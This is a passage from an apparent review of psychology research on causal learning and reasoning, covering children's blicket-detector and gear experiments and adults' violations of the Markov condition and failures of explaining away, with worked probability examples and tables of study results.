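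Children were less accurate in the opposite direction, when they had to predict what the gears would do from a picture of how they were arranged. Schulz and colleagues showed 16 other children the picture of the correct arrangement and asked whether each gear would spin without its partner. For each arrangement, between 44% and 50% of the children got both predictions right, compared with 25% by guessing, and only two children were right about all four arrangements. This is weak evidence that children store a network they can use equally well for any task, although some of them may have had trouble interpreting the pictures.

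Another 40 children played freely with the toy, alone or in pairs. Of the 18 who happened to produce all the evidence needed to identify a chain, only 7 chose the correct one. Ten thought that each gear turned by itself, perhaps because the gears looked identical. Children may still choose informative actions when they have few options. Lapidow and Walker let four- to six-year-olds decide which of two gears to remove, and the children clearly preferred the removal that would reveal how the toy worked.

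### Machines that need two blocks

An "and" machine lights up only when two blickets are on it. It can have the same arrows as the usual "or" machine and differ only in how the causes combine. In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014) compared how four- and five-year-olds and adults learn the two rules. Participants first saw clear evidence for one rule, and then an ambiguous set of events with new blocks. For example, a new block might not light the machine by itself, but light it together with a second new block. Only the second block is a blicket under the "or" rule, while both are under the "and" rule.

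Children and adults did equally well with the "or" rule, but children did substantially better with the "and" rule, according to *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*. Wente et al. (2017) note that the children in earlier studies of this kind all came from middle- and upper-middle-class backgrounds. The same pattern also appeared among low-income children and adults in Peru and among low-income children in Head Start, the US preschool programme.

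Bayes' rule can explain this if adults start out more confident that machines follow the "or" rule. Suppose, using invented figures, that the evidence favours "and" by 10 to 1. A child who started with a 30% probability for the "and" rule should raise it to 81%, but an adult who started at 5% should reach only 34%. Adults would do worse because their experience of ordinary machines misleads them, even though they reason just as well. *When Younger Learners Can Be Better* (2015) offers this as one of two explanations. The other is that young minds are naturally more flexible and exploratory, though less efficient.

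In either case, the children learned a rule about how causes combine and applied it to another set of blocks. A network for a particular set of blocks doesn't contain such a rule. Lucas and colleagues represent this learning with a hierarchical Bayesian model, whose lower level represents beliefs about individual networks and whose higher level represents beliefs about what such networks tend to be like. If this is right, a causal Bayes network describes only the lower level of what the children know.

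### Simpler explanations

Associative theorists can account for backwards blocking, as Gopnik and colleagues accept, by changing the Rescorla-Wagner equation so that a cue loses strength when the outcome occurs without it. But the modified rule doesn't explain the puppet results, because it doesn't distinguish movements the experimenter caused from those she didn't. It also has trouble with base rates. Every new block could start with a strength that reflects how common blickets are, but Griffiths and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain how children learn the starting value. A single strength also can't distinguish a box in which every block works 10% of the time from one in which 10% of the blocks always work.

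Simple logic is harder to rule out. In the screening-off task, a child only has to remember what each block did by itself. When A and B light the machine together and A fails alone, B must be a blicket by elimination. Most two-year-olds can make this inference, but most 19-month-olds can't, according to *Investigating the development of causal inference by studying variability*. The gear toy never fails, so each arrangement produces its own pattern of spinning and still gears. Children can discard the pictures that don't fit. The effect of base rates on four-year-olds is better evidence for probabilistic reasoning, because logic alone can't settle whether B is a blicket in that task.

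The original backwards-blocking result is more ambiguous than it looks. About half of the blocks in the warm-up were blickets, so the correct probability for B is 50%, well above the 31% that the children gave on average. The youngest children said "yes" 50% of the time, but so would children who were guessing. The comparison with B in the other condition doesn't resolve this, because there B was certain to be a blicket. A better comparison is with a pair of blocks that the experimenter never separates. By Bayes' rule, each block in such a pair has a 67% chance of being a blicket, so the expected effect is only a fall from 67% to 50%.

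McCormack, Butterfill and colleagues found competition between causes in five- and six-year-olds but not in four-year-olds. They found the same age difference when they asked children whether the machine would have gone off without one of the two blocks. This counts against the claim that a general ability is in place by three or four, though a small predicted effect is easy to miss. The older children's results fit Bayesian learning well. These children showed as much blocking when the trials with A alone came after the trials with both blocks as when they came before, and Bayes' rule gives the same result for the same observations in any order. The ordinary Rescorla-Wagner equation predicts blocking only when the trials with A alone come first.

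Children succeed even later on harder tasks. *Of Blickets, Butterflies, and Baby Dinosaurs* tested whether children could work backwards from an effect when it depended on the combination of blocks. Most four- to seven-year-olds performed at chance, and only eight- to ten-year-olds were generally above it. Success with two blocks therefore doesn't imply that a child can handle a network of realistic size.

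We also know little about how children learn from unreliable causes. The blicket tasks need only a few trials because the child can assume that the machine is reliable. One trial is enough to suspect that a switch turns on a light, but not that a pill relieves headaches. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that their gear experiments don't show whether children could learn from noisy data, which is mostly what children encounter outside the laboratory. But when Griffiths and colleagues varied whether the machine seemed reliable, four-year-olds' judgments changed in the direction the model predicts.

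When outcomes are less predictable, children also make some of the same errors as adults. *Causal illusions in children when the outcome is frequent* found that children as young as six can see a connection between unrelated events when the outcome is common. This may be partly reasonable, because data in which the effect nearly always occurs are weak evidence against a causal link, as the headache example in section 2 showed. But that justifies only being unsure about the link, whereas the children in one experiment thought that the character with more frequent successes deserved the trophy.

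### Varied answers as samples

Children of the same age often give different answers to the same question, and one child may change her answer when asked again. In the base-rate experiment, four-year-olds called B a blicket about 80% of the time when blickets were common and about 20% of the time when they were rare, close to the calculated probabilities of 83% and 17%. If every child had always chosen the likelier answer, the figures would have been 100% and 0%.

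Denison, Bonawitz, Gopnik and Griffiths (2013) proposed that this variation comes from sampling. A child would pick one hypothesis at random, with a chance equal to its posterior probability (its probability after the evidence), and answer as if it were true. She would not have to compare every possible network each time, and the answers of a group of such children would match the posterior distribution, even though each child gave only one answer. Gopnik (2021) maintains that very young children learn causal models from data in the ways Pearl suggested, and lists sampling among the new frontiers of this research.

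The 80% and 20% figures are weak evidence for sampling, because they could also come from children who usually choose the likelier answer and sometimes guess at random. Denison and her colleagues therefore varied the probabilities. Four- and five-year-olds saw a collection of coloured blocks, one of which fell unseen into a machine, and guessed its colour. Their guesses followed the proportions of the colours. When the experimenters selected the block in two steps, so that a colour's chance of selection differed from its share of all the blocks, the guesses followed the chance of selection. A child's guesses were also less alike when made a week apart, as one would expect if the child drew a fresh sample each time.

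These experiments support the idea that children guess by sampling, but guessing a colour doesn't require them to learn which arrows exist. If children do sample, one child's wrong answer doesn't refute the theory. A fair test needs enough answers, at several different probabilities, to compare their distribution with the calculated one.

### Do children respect the Markov condition?

Most of the blicket experiments bear on the Markov condition only indirectly. A child who sees that B adds nothing once A is on the machine, and concludes that B is not a cause, has inferred a missing arrow from an independence. The condition also supports the reverse inference, from an accepted network to judgments of independence. Gopnik and colleagues thought that researchers could hardly test the condition separately from the rest of the theory, so they tested the theory as a whole.

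Reliable machines can't provide the second kind of test, because a Markov violation can show up only if the common cause sometimes fails to produce its effects. Suppose that parties always lead to both wine and insomnia. Someone who knows there was a party can already be certain of the insomnia, so hearing about the wine can't make her more confident of it.

Researchers have begun to study children's sensitivity to the Markov condition more directly. They showed 55 three- and four-year-olds three boxes on a screen. Red semicircles came out of all the boxes or only some of them, and the children had to work out which box was the cause. The researchers then showed them two events side by side, one that preserved the conditional relations from training and one that broke them, and asked which was more like what they had seen before. The children favoured the consistent event by odds of about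 1.8 to 1, but it had also appeared during training, so they may simply have recognised it. The researchers planned a second experiment in which both events would be new. Even that experiment would not test how children predict one effect of a known common cause after learning about another, the judgment that would reveal a Markov violation.

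## Do people treat variables as independent when the network says they are?

In the earlier example, parties cause both wine drinking and insomnia, so someone who knows there was a party should ignore the wine when judging how likely insomnia is. Adults often don't. In *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (2025), the psychologist Bob Rehder counts more than a dozen studies that found Markov violations. People usually judge one effect of a known cause to be more likely when another effect is present than when it is absent.

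Most of the successes in the earlier experiments depend on which arrows a person thinks exist. The Markov condition concerns the arrows missing from the network, which let a person ignore most of what she knows when answering a question.

### Shrimp and interest rates

Rehder and Burnett ran one of the first tests in *Inferring Unobserved Category Features With Causal Knowledge* (2002). They taught 54 people at Northwestern University about invented categories, such as a kind of shrimp with four features, each of which 75% of the shrimp had. A third of the participants also learned that one feature, a high level of a neurotransmitter, causes the other three: a long-lasting flight response, an accelerated sleep cycle and high body weight. After passing a test on these facts without a mistake, they read descriptions of individual shrimp and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely each was to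 have a feature the description left out.

These participants relied heavily on the cause, the neurotransmitter. When a shrimp had only one of the three listed features, they rated another effect 71 on average if that feature was high neurotransmitter and 25 if it was one of the effects. But once they knew the neurotransmitter's level, the other effects should have made no difference. When it was high, the average rating rose from 71 with neither of the other effects to 81 with one and 93 with both. When it was normal, the rating rose from 7 to 25 to 33.

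Another third of the participants heard the 75% figures but nothing about causes. Their ratings also rose with the number of other features, from 37 with none to 74 with three, about as steeply as the ratings of people who had learned the causes. So at least part of the error seems to come from a general expectation that an animal typical in some ways will be typical in others. But 8 of the 18 people who had learned the causes mostly ignored the other effects, as the Markov condition requires.

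Walsh and Sloman (2004), in *Revising causal beliefs*, also found Markov violations when people reasoned about common causes. Rehder and Burnett (2005) described many kinds of Markov violation and explained them by suggesting that people assume all the features of a category share a hidden cause. That assumption is reasonable for a species of shrimp but less so for an economy, which is one reason to test people on other material.

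Rehder's later experiments used variables such as interest rates. In *Testing a Process Model of Causal Reasoning With Inhibitory Causal Links* (Rehder and Davis, 2021), a student at New York University might read that low interest rates cause small trade deficits, because cheap loans let businesses invest in technology and export cheaper products. The student also read that low interest rates cause high retirement savings. After a test on these facts, the student answered questions such as how probable it is that an economy with low interest rates and normal retirement savings has a small trade deficit. Answers were on a scale from 0% to 100%, and the causal relations stayed on the screen.

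In the stated network, retirement savings are irrelevant once the interest rate is known, so the numbers in each row of the table should be equal. The numbers are average ratings that also include answers from students who reasoned about the weather or society.

| | Other effect absent | Other effect unknown | Other effect present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause present | 72.5 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| Cause absent | 17.5 | 28.1 | 38.8 |

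The cause moves the rating by 57 points when the other effect is unknown. The supposedly irrelevant effect moves it by 18 or 21 points, about a third as much. Ordinary beliefs about economics are unlikely to explain this, because Rehder varied which values went together. For example, some participants in his experiments learned that high interest rates had the same effects.

Rehder (2014), in *Independence and dependence in human causal reasoning*, had already found in five experiments that people have a "small but tenacious" tendency to violate the Markov condition. The error appeared even when participants had to choose the situation in which a variable was more likely to be present, so it doesn't depend on how people use a rating scale. A deadline for answering made no difference, which suggests that some people make the error after careful thought.

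Rehder distinguished causal reasoning, which respects the network's independences, from "associative" reasoning, in which the presence of one variable implies the presence of any variable causally related to it. About a quarter of his participants made 60% of the associative errors, averaging 4.5 times as many per person as the rest. An average gap of 15 points may describe few individuals, because it combines people who largely follow the network with people who largely don't.

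### The size of the gap

We can measure a Markov violation as the judged probability of a variable when an irrelevant variable is present, minus its judged probability when the irrelevant variable is absent. The correct difference is zero. *Comparing Mediation Inferences and Explaining Away Inferences on Three Variable Causal Structures* (Derringer and Rottman, 2018) collected the sizes of these violations from three earlier articles. One of those articles, *Mechanistic beliefs determine adherence to the Markov property in causal reasoning* (Park and Sloman, 2013), found more violations when both causal links worked through the same mechanism.

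| Study | How participants learned the relations | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Park and Sloman, third experiment | Observed cases | −0.01, 0.01, 0.19, 0.21 |
| Rottman and Hastie (2016) | Causal diagram and observed cases | 0.19, 0.13 |
| Rehder and Waldmann (2017) | Descriptions, observed cases or both | 0.06, 0.15 |

A verbal description can leave people unsure whether a cause also acts directly on its remote effects. Observed cases can remove the doubt, and money gives people a reason to use them. In *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, an early report of the work in the table, Rottman and Hastie (2015) gave 51 students in Chicago both observed cases and money. Where the correct answer was 0.75 in a chain, the students gave 0.78 with the irrelevant variable present and 0.59 with it absent. With a common cause, they gave 0.77 and 0.65 where the correct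 answer was again 0.75.

The error was also more widespread than Rehder's figures might suggest. Each of the 51 students made 12 judgments, and 44 of them gave higher answers on average when the irrelevant variable was present. The difference was statistically significant for 19 of those 44 and for none of the other seven. Most people seem to make the error to some degree, and a minority seem to make it often.

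The same students did treat two causes as independent when their shared effect was unknown. They put the probability of one cause at 0.52 when the other was present and 0.51 when it was absent; the correct answer was 0.50 in both cases. So they did not simply assume that all the variables in a diagram are correlated.

### Microbes without a story

People can't make mistakes by adding to a causal story if they don't have one. Derringer and Rottman recruited 230 people through Amazon's MTurk and paid them $3 each plus bonuses for accurate predictions. The participants learned about invented microbes that differed in features such as colour, the length of their cilia (tiny hairs) and the shape of their nucleus. They had to work out how the features were related, without being told whether they were related at all.

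Each person learned two of four sets of data. In the set that tested the Markov condition, one feature connected the other two and could equally have been the middle of a chain or a common cause. For one participant, the connecting feature might be colour, with blue microbes tending to have long cilia and oval nuclei. The features' roles and the pairings of their values were random, so nobody could do well by matching "high" with "high".

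The participants saw 58 microbes from this set, one at a time. For each microbe, they estimated the probability of one feature before seeing anything else, again after seeing a second feature, and again after seeing the third. Then they saw the feature they had been estimating. In the example, 20 of the 24 blue microbes with long cilia had an oval nucleus, as did 4 of the 5 blue microbes with short cilia. The correct probabilities of an oval nucleus are therefore 0.83 and 0.80, so someone who knows that a microbe is blue can practically ignore its cilia.

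The participants' average answers were 0.75 and 0.52, a gap of 0.23 where it should have been 0.03. This gap is larger than any in the table above, and it shows that they treated cilia and nucleus as related even after they knew the colour. They had learned the direct relations reasonably well, giving 0.70 and 0.73 in the two directions where the correct value was 0.83.

Part of the gap may be due to caution, because people saw only five blue microbes with short cilia. Suppose a learner considers the two groups of blue microbes separately and starts out thinking that every proportion of oval nuclei is equally likely. After seeing the data, this learner should answer 21/26 = 0.81 for long cilia and 5/7 = 0.71 for short cilia. This gap of 0.09 is less than half the observed one. Individual answers also varied widely, and many distributions of answers in the experiment had peaks at 0, 0.5 and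 1. The average of 0.52 probably combines answers from people who were unsure with answers from people who held firm but opposite views.

Rehder and Waldmann found the smallest errors among people who learned from data alone, which suggested that instructions about causes were the main source. The microbe study shows that experience alone can produce the error. But its participants were not given a causal network, so their answers are evidence about which dependences people learn from data, and only indirect evidence about how people reason once they accept a network.

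### Longer networks, exact amounts and prevention

One natural explanation is that information spreads along the arrows when it should stop, much as thinking of one word brings related words to mind. If so, the effect should weaken with distance in the network. To test this, Rehder (2016, *Beyond Markov*) taught 48 students a common-cause network with five variables, in which each of the two effects had an effect of its own. For example, low interest rates caused small trade deficits, which caused high job mobility. Low interest rates also caused high retirement savings, which caused low income taxes.

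When the students knew that interest rates were low, they thought a small trade deficit was about 15 points more likely if retirement savings were high. The gap was about the same for the more distant pair, job mobility and income taxes. It was no smaller when the students also knew the trade deficit and the level of savings, even though three known variables then stood between them. This is good evidence against leakage.

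Another 48 students learned a network with the arrows reversed, so that two causal paths led to one effect. They thought one direct cause was about 10 points more likely when the other was present, even when they were told nothing about the effect. This differs from the result in Chicago, where students had seen cases as well as a diagram. Seeing cases may help people treat separate causes as independent, even if it doesn't stop them from linking two effects of the same cause.

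Rehder proposed that people overestimate the probability of two typical states of a causal system, one with every variable present and one with every variable absent. His "dual prototype" model multiplies the probabilities of these two states in the correct joint distribution by a constant, then rescales everything to add up to 1. Suppose a present cause produces each of its two effects with probability 0.84. Doubling the weight of the two typical states raises the probability of one effect to 0.91 when the cause and the other effect are present, but leaves it at 0.84 when the cause is present and the other effect is absent. A single extra parameter therefore creates the gap, and in the longer network it does so regardless of distance. The fitted model's predictions were within about four points of the students' ratings on average.

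In their other answers, the students rated the common cause at 27 when neither direct effect was present, 57 when one was and 82 when both were, as people would if they thought the links were unreliable. These ratings count against the possibility that the students took "causes" to mean "always causes", in which case the mixed states would contradict what they had read.

People may also violate independence because the categories are vague. If interest rates are low but savings are normal, someone might reasonably guess that rates are only slightly low, and so expect less of an effect on the trade deficit. Exact amounts remove the need to guess, so Rottman and Hastie gave 50 students variables that ranged from 0 to 100. For a common cause, each additional point on the irrelevant variable still raised the students' predictions by 0.06 to 0.31 points (95% confidence interval). For a chain,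 the interval ran from −0.06 to 0.20, so the students may have made no error. Vague categories may therefore explain some of the violations in chains, but they can't explain all of those with common causes.

The error reverses when the common cause produces one effect and prevents the other. Rehder and Davis told some students that low interest rates cause small trade deficits but prevent high retirement savings. These students thought a small deficit was less likely when savings were high, even though they knew the interest rate, which should again have made savings irrelevant. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* extended the tests to four variables, with two effects of a common cause acting together on a fourth variable. The gap was 9.6 points when every link was positive, and there was no reliable gap when one of the four links was preventive.

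People can also lean on the Markov condition too much. It seems obvious that if A makes B more likely and B makes C more likely, then A makes C more likely. In a chain of unreliable causes, only the Markov condition guarantees this. Suppose, with invented figures, that we compare ten patients who took a drug with ten who didn't:

| | Patients with B | Of these, with C | Patients without B | Of these, with C |
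|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug (A) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| No drug | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2 |

A drug raises the rate of B from 30% to 70%, and B raises the rate of C from 30% to 70%, but C occurs in half of the patients with or without the drug. Someone who knew only the two links and assumed the Markov condition would expect C in 58% of patients with the drug and 42% without it. Von Sydow, Hagmayer and Meder (2016), in *Transitive reasoning distorts induction in causal chains*, found that this kind of reasoning distorts what people learn about such chains. So people may assume the Markov condition when learning from data that violate it, although they disregard it when predicting one variable from two others.

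### One pattern with several names

In both kinds of error, people expect too much agreement among the variables in a causal system. Rehder called this an associative bias. Rottman and Hastie called it a monotonicity assumption, meaning that each additional variable that is present makes the unknown one seem more likely. Rehder and Waldmann called it the "rich-get-richer" principle. Derringer and Rottman think these are all essentially the same idea, which they call cue consistency.

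The results with preventive causes show that the names that refer only to presence are too simple. When low interest rates prevent high savings, the expected combination is low rates, a small deficit and normal savings. High savings are then evidence against a small deficit. People seem to expect variables to agree with the causal story, which means "present goes with present" only if every cause promotes its effect.

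The errors were larger on questions where the two known variables conflicted. In Chicago, the answers were within 0.03 of the correct value when the variables agreed, but 0.10 to 0.16 too low when they conflicted. The answers about microbes were 0.08 too low when the variables agreed and 0.28 too low when they conflicted. People who see a cause without one of its usual effects apparently become less confident in the other effect too. They might believe the effects are connected, or they might just be unsure what to do with conflicting evidence.

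### Damage to the three readings

The weakest reading, matching, still holds if we allow the network extra arrows. In the interest-rate experiment, the rating with the other effect unknown (85.0) lies between the ratings with it absent (72.5) and present (90.0), as coherence requires. Since the two effects play the same role, we can use 0.85 as the probability of the other effect too. Weighting the two ratings by 0.15 and 0.85 then gives 87.4, close to the actual 85.0. The answers about microbes are almost as close, with a calculated value of 0.69 and an actual average of 0.73. These averages are nearly coherent, so a network with an extra arrow between the two effects would fit them fairly well.

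That repair makes the network much less compact. The five-variable network about interest rates needs only nine numbers, because each variable except the first has one direct cause. If people treat even its most distant variables as related after learning everything in between, we have to keep adding arrows until the network needs all 31 numbers in the full table. It would still match people's answers but would no longer explain how they can ignore irrelevant facts.

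These results count less strongly against the claim that people store a causal network. People distinguish causes from effects in these experiments, and when they predict an effect, they rely on its cause far more than on the cause's other effects. The results from the remaining third of Rehder and Burnett's participants, who saw 48 examples of a category without hearing about causes, are harder to reconcile with the claim. In those examples, one feature tended to accompany the others. Participants gave lower ratings of category membership to examples that broke this pattern, so they had noticed it, yet most of them didn't use it when they predicted a missing feature. If people store one representation for every task, they should have used the pattern in both tasks. However, these participants may have learned a set of correlations rather than a causal network.

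These results count most against the claim that people calculate correctly on the network. In a common-cause network, the two effects are independent given the cause, however strong the links are, so no assumption about link strength can explain a gap of 15 or 20 points. Participants gave such answers after passing a test on the causal relations, and with those relations still in front of them. Either they reasoned with a network that included more than the one on the screen, or they calculated incorrectly on the network they had.

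## Do people lower their belief in one cause when they find another?

People usually lower their belief in one cause when they find another, but by much less than a causal network requires. When an effect is known to have occurred, finding one of its causes should make the other less likely. Markov violations seem to come from expecting everything in a causal story to agree, and here that expectation would make the other cause seem more likely. In the fever network, a doctor who knows that her patient has a fever should give the virus a probability of 0.64 if the bacterium is absent and 0.38 if it is present. Psychologists usually measure explaining away by this difference, here 0.26.

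The same logic applies outside medicine. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of a university that admits some students for their ability and others partly because their parents are rich. Having rich parents is then evidence of lower ability among its students, even if wealth and ability are unrelated among applicants.

### Explaining away and mutual exclusion

Suppose the doctor believes nobody can carry both germs at once. Finding the bacterium then rules out the virus even in a patient whose temperature nobody has taken, so the inference doesn't depend on explaining the fever. If the germs are independent, finding the bacterium in a patient with a fever never lowers the probability of the virus below its base rate of 0.33.

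In *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010) distinguish two terms that psychologists often treat as synonyms. In explaining away, belief in the first cause falls back to its base rate, and in discounting it falls below that rate. They cite experiments that found each pattern. But some apparent discounting came from the questionnaires. Many older studies of how people explain behaviour used a single scale running from the person to the situation, so participants could not give more weight to one without giving less to the other. According to a 1998 review by McClure, many of the effects disappeared when researchers stopped using such scales.

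For decades, psychologists disagreed about whether people discount too much, too little or about the right amount, partly because they had no standard to judge by. Michael Morris and Richard Larrick proposed one in 1995. As Khemlani and Oppenheimer summarise it, how much people should discount depends on how common the cause is, how reliably a cause produces the effect, whether the causes occur independently, and how many there are. Morris and Larrick also measured people's own assumptions about these factors, and concluded that some supposed biases were coherent inferences from those assumptions.

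People's answers also depend on what they learn about the second cause. In *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, Fischhoff and Shaklee (1977) asked people how likely it was that one possible cause had influenced an event. Learning that a second possible cause was present didn't change people's answers, but learning that it had definitely influenced the event lowered them. In the fever network, the probability that the virus contributed to a fever falls from 0.43 to 0.28 if the bacterium is present, and to 0.22 if the bacterium definitely contributed. So the participants ignored the second cause's presence, which should have accounted for most of the drop.

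### People who have seen the cases

People who are told only that X and Z both cause Y don't know how strong the causes are, so they can't work out how far finding one should lower their belief in the other. Rottman and Hastie therefore showed the students in their Chicago experiment 32 cases as well as a diagram. Each cause was high in half of the cases. The effect was high in none of the cases with no high cause, half of those with one, and three quarters of those with two. The students then estimated the probability that one cause was high, given that the effect was high.

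| The other cause | Correct answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Unknown | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Low | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The gap between the last row and the first should have been 0.40, but it was −0.01. Most of the correct gap comes from the last row, where the only other cause is low, so the remaining one must be high. Most two-year-olds can do this kind of elimination with a blicket detector, yet the students' average answer in that row was far from certainty.

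The students' average belief in one cause also rose from 0.59 to 0.70 when they learned that the other was present, when it should have fallen. No single network could produce all three averages, because the probability when the other cause is unknown has to lie between the probabilities when it is present and when it is absent. Averaging over people with very different beliefs could still produce these results, even if each person's beliefs were coherent.

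Rottman and Hastie's 2016 article adds an experiment with more extreme probabilities. The correct gap was 0.67, but the students' gap was 0.17. Their gap was larger when the correct gap was larger, so they were using the data to some extent.

Derringer and Rottman also tested explaining away with their invented microbes, where participants saw cases but were told nothing about causes. The features that served as causes were fairly common in one data set and rare in the other. In the set where they were rare, only one of the six microbes with the effect and the first cause also had the second cause, so the correct probability of the second cause in such a microbe was 0.17. The average answer was 0.66. Six cases are few, but even a cautious learner who began by treating every proportion as equally likely would have answered 0.25.

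The table compares these results with two from a study by Rehder and Waldmann, described below.

| Study | Correct gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rottman and Hastie, first experiment | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Rottman and Hastie, second experiment | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Rehder and Waldmann, two conditions | 0.46 | about 0.15 and 0.25 |
| Derringer and Rottman, common causes | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Derringer and Rottman, rare causes | 0.46 | −0.11 |

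People do somewhat better with exact amounts. If a child's IQ were exactly the average of the parents' IQs, a mother with an IQ of 120 and a child with 100 would imply a father with 80. Rottman and Hastie gave 50 students similar but noisier data, in which each extra point on one cause should have lowered their estimate of the other by 0.8 points. The median student lowered it by 0.44, and only five went past 0.8. So most of these students understood that the causes trade off, but not by how much. But when they didn't know the effect, they treated the two independent causes as positively related.

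### A true story that made the answers worse

In *Failures of explaining away and screening off* (2017), Rehder and Waldmann ran two experiments with 144 people each, one on explaining away and one on screening off. They compared people who learned about causes by reading a causal story, studying a sheet of data, or doing both.

Participants might read a story in which high urbanisation causes high social mobility, because big cities offer many opportunities. In the same story, low interest in religion also causes high mobility, because people without religious restraint pursue wealth. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely a society was to have one of these features, given what they knew about the others.

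People who had only the data gave the most accurate answers. Based on the data, the gap should have been 0.46, and Derringer and Rottman report gaps of about 0.15 and 0.25 in two of the conditions. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* reports a gap of 0.09 for the 48 people who had only the story. The 0.25 gap therefore presumably belongs to the group with only the data, and the 0.15 gap to the group with both the data and the story.

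This result is strange if people calculate on a causal network. The group with both had all the information the data group had, plus a correct description of the arrows, and extra correct information can't make someone who calculates correctly do worse. Missing causal strengths can't explain the result, because the data supplied them.

A more likely explanation is that the story changed how people used the data. The story links particular values of the variables by presenting cities, secular attitudes and social mobility as features of a modern society. Someone who knows that a society is mobile and urban can then guess that it is secular too, which is another example of the rich-get-richer principle.

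A person with only the data has no such picture to complete. She can look at the mobile societies that are not urban and count how many are secular. This gives the right answer without any arrows, so the data group's success is not evidence that they used a causal network. Participants in the microbe experiment had no story either, but they saw the microbes one at a time and had to answer from memory instead of looking and counting, which may explain why they did so badly.

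Causal stories don't always make people's judgments worse. In the mammogram problem, citing benign cysts as a cause of false positives helped people use the false-positive rate, which they would otherwise have misused, whereas people in Rehder and Waldmann's study could already get the answer from the data.

### Do people accept that the causes are independent?

Researchers usually calculate the correct values for stories like these by assuming a noisy-OR, with causes that occur independently and don't affect each other's strength. People may not share these assumptions. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues tested this in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (2020), using an invented disease, Ling fever, that three types of mosquito carry. For each type, every islander had a 70% chance of being bitten by an infected mosquito. A bite transmitted the disease 90% of the time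 for one type, 50% for another and 10% for the third. Nothing else caused the disease. A rash developed in 90% of people with the fever and 10% of those without it.

The 37 participants learned one fact about an islander's health, then whether a mosquito of one type had bitten her. They judged whether this made a bite from another type more likely, less likely or neither. The published ratios between their answers imply these percentages:

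| Known at first | Then learned | Correct change | Lower | Same | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | Bite | Down 4 points | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| Fever | No bite | Up 16 points | 1% | 32% | 66% |
| No fever | Bite | None | 42% | 50% | 8% |
| No fever | No bite | None | 32% | 43% | 24% |
| No rash | Bite | Up 4 points | 54% | 39% | 7% |

The first two rows suggest that people notice a change only when it is large enough. Most chose the right direction when the correct change was 16 points, and most answered "same" when it was 4. Cruz and colleagues calculated the correct change for many similar problems and found that it rarely exceeds 20 points. So some people who reportedly failed to explain away may have missed the change because it was small. This can't account for the students in Chicago, who should have lowered their estimate by 11 points but raised it by 11.

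The rows without fever test independence more directly. Under a noisy-OR, causes stay independent when the effect is absent. In the doctor's network, for example, a patient without a fever has a 0.14 probability of having the virus whether or not the bacterium is present. But if two bites together were worse than a noisy-OR allows, someone with both would be especially unlikely to stay well, so a healthy person with one bite probably did not get the other.

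In the third row, 42% of the answers fit this idea, but the fourth row fits it badly. If bites reinforce each other, learning that a healthy person escaped one bite should make the other bite more likely, but "lower" was a more common answer than "higher". So people may doubt that the causes act independently, but they don't seem to hold a definite alternative.

In practice trials, Cruz and colleagues also asked participants for the probability of two bites and of at least one bite. The answers were consistent with independence no more often than expected by chance. This is weak evidence that participants didn't see the bites as independent, because a person can believe two events are independent without knowing to multiply their probabilities.

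The last row shows the clearest mistake in the experiment. The absence of a rash suggests that the person isn't ill, but a bite makes illness more likely again, which should raise the probability of another bite. Only 7% of the answers were correct. Cruz and colleagues compare this to the trouble people have with double negatives, and note that the result needs replication.

### Propensities and divided belief

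People may also interpret probability differently. Tešić, Liefgreen and Lagnado (2020) proposed two habits that would each reduce explaining away in *The propensity interpretation of probability and diagnostic split in explaining away*. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin out of sight, and a bell rings if at least one coin lands heads. If it rings, the probability that the first coin landed heads is 2/3. If we then learn that the second coin landed heads, that probability returns to 1/2.

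Someone who thinks of probability as a propensity, a physical tendency of the coin, may answer 1/2 both times because the bell doesn't make the coin any less fair. That answer is correct about the coin's propensity, but the question was what to believe about how the coin landed, given the evidence.

The other habit, the diagnostic split, is to divide belief between the possible causes as if their probabilities had to add up to 1. Two equally likely causes each get 1/2. If one is twice as likely as the other beforehand, they get 2/3 and 1/3. This is a mistake because it treats independent causes as mutually exclusive, when both coins may have landed heads.

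Someone with either habit shows no drop in the coin problem, even though her final answer of 1/2 is correct. She went wrong earlier, by not raising her estimate when the bell rang. An experimenter who measured only the drop would wrongly conclude that she can't explain away.

In his thesis, *Explanation and argument*, Tešić (2020) shows when each habit causes little error. If each of two causes has a 10% chance of occurring and always produces the effect, the correct probability of either cause given the effect is 0.53, close to the 0.50 of a diagnostic split. If each has a 90% chance, the correct probability is 0.91, close to the unchanged 0.90 of a propensity. An experiment therefore needs base rates in between to reveal either habit. Tešić and his colleagues varied the base rates and used stories about coins, balls in a container and a dinner party. They again found too little explaining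 away, and some support for both habits.

Neither habit explains the Chicago results well. Rottman and Hastie asked how many of 20 new people would have a high level of the cause, which is hard to interpret as a question about a physical tendency. Both habits would also produce an answer of 0.50 when the other cause is high, but the students' average was 0.70.

### How much of the shortfall is error?

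When people have only a story, a small gap need not be an error, because they have to guess how strong the causes are and how often the effect occurs without them. If the doctor thinks that other causes produce fever in half of patients with neither infection, instead of a fifth, the correct gap falls from 0.26 to 0.09, which happens to be the gap among Rehder and Waldmann's story readers.

The readers' answers to other questions weaken this defence. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) fitted a causal network to all of each reader's judgments, leaving the strengths and base rates free to vary. A network with the average of these fitted values would produce a gap of about 0.18. This calculation is rough, because a network with average values may not behave like the average person, but it suggests that the readers explained away about half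 as much as their own beliefs about the causes implied they should.

People also rated one cause as more likely when the other was present, even when they knew nothing about the effect. No choice of causal strengths or background causes can produce this in the stated network.

The shortfall is harder to excuse when people have seen the data. In the table of studies above, average gaps range from about half of the correct value to slightly below zero. The Chicago students knew from the cases how strong the causes were, and they treated the causes as independent when the effect was unknown, so most of their shortfall looks like error. For people who have only read a story, perhaps half of the shortfall looks like error, and the rest may be a reasonable guess about causes that nobody mentioned.

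### Language models on the same task

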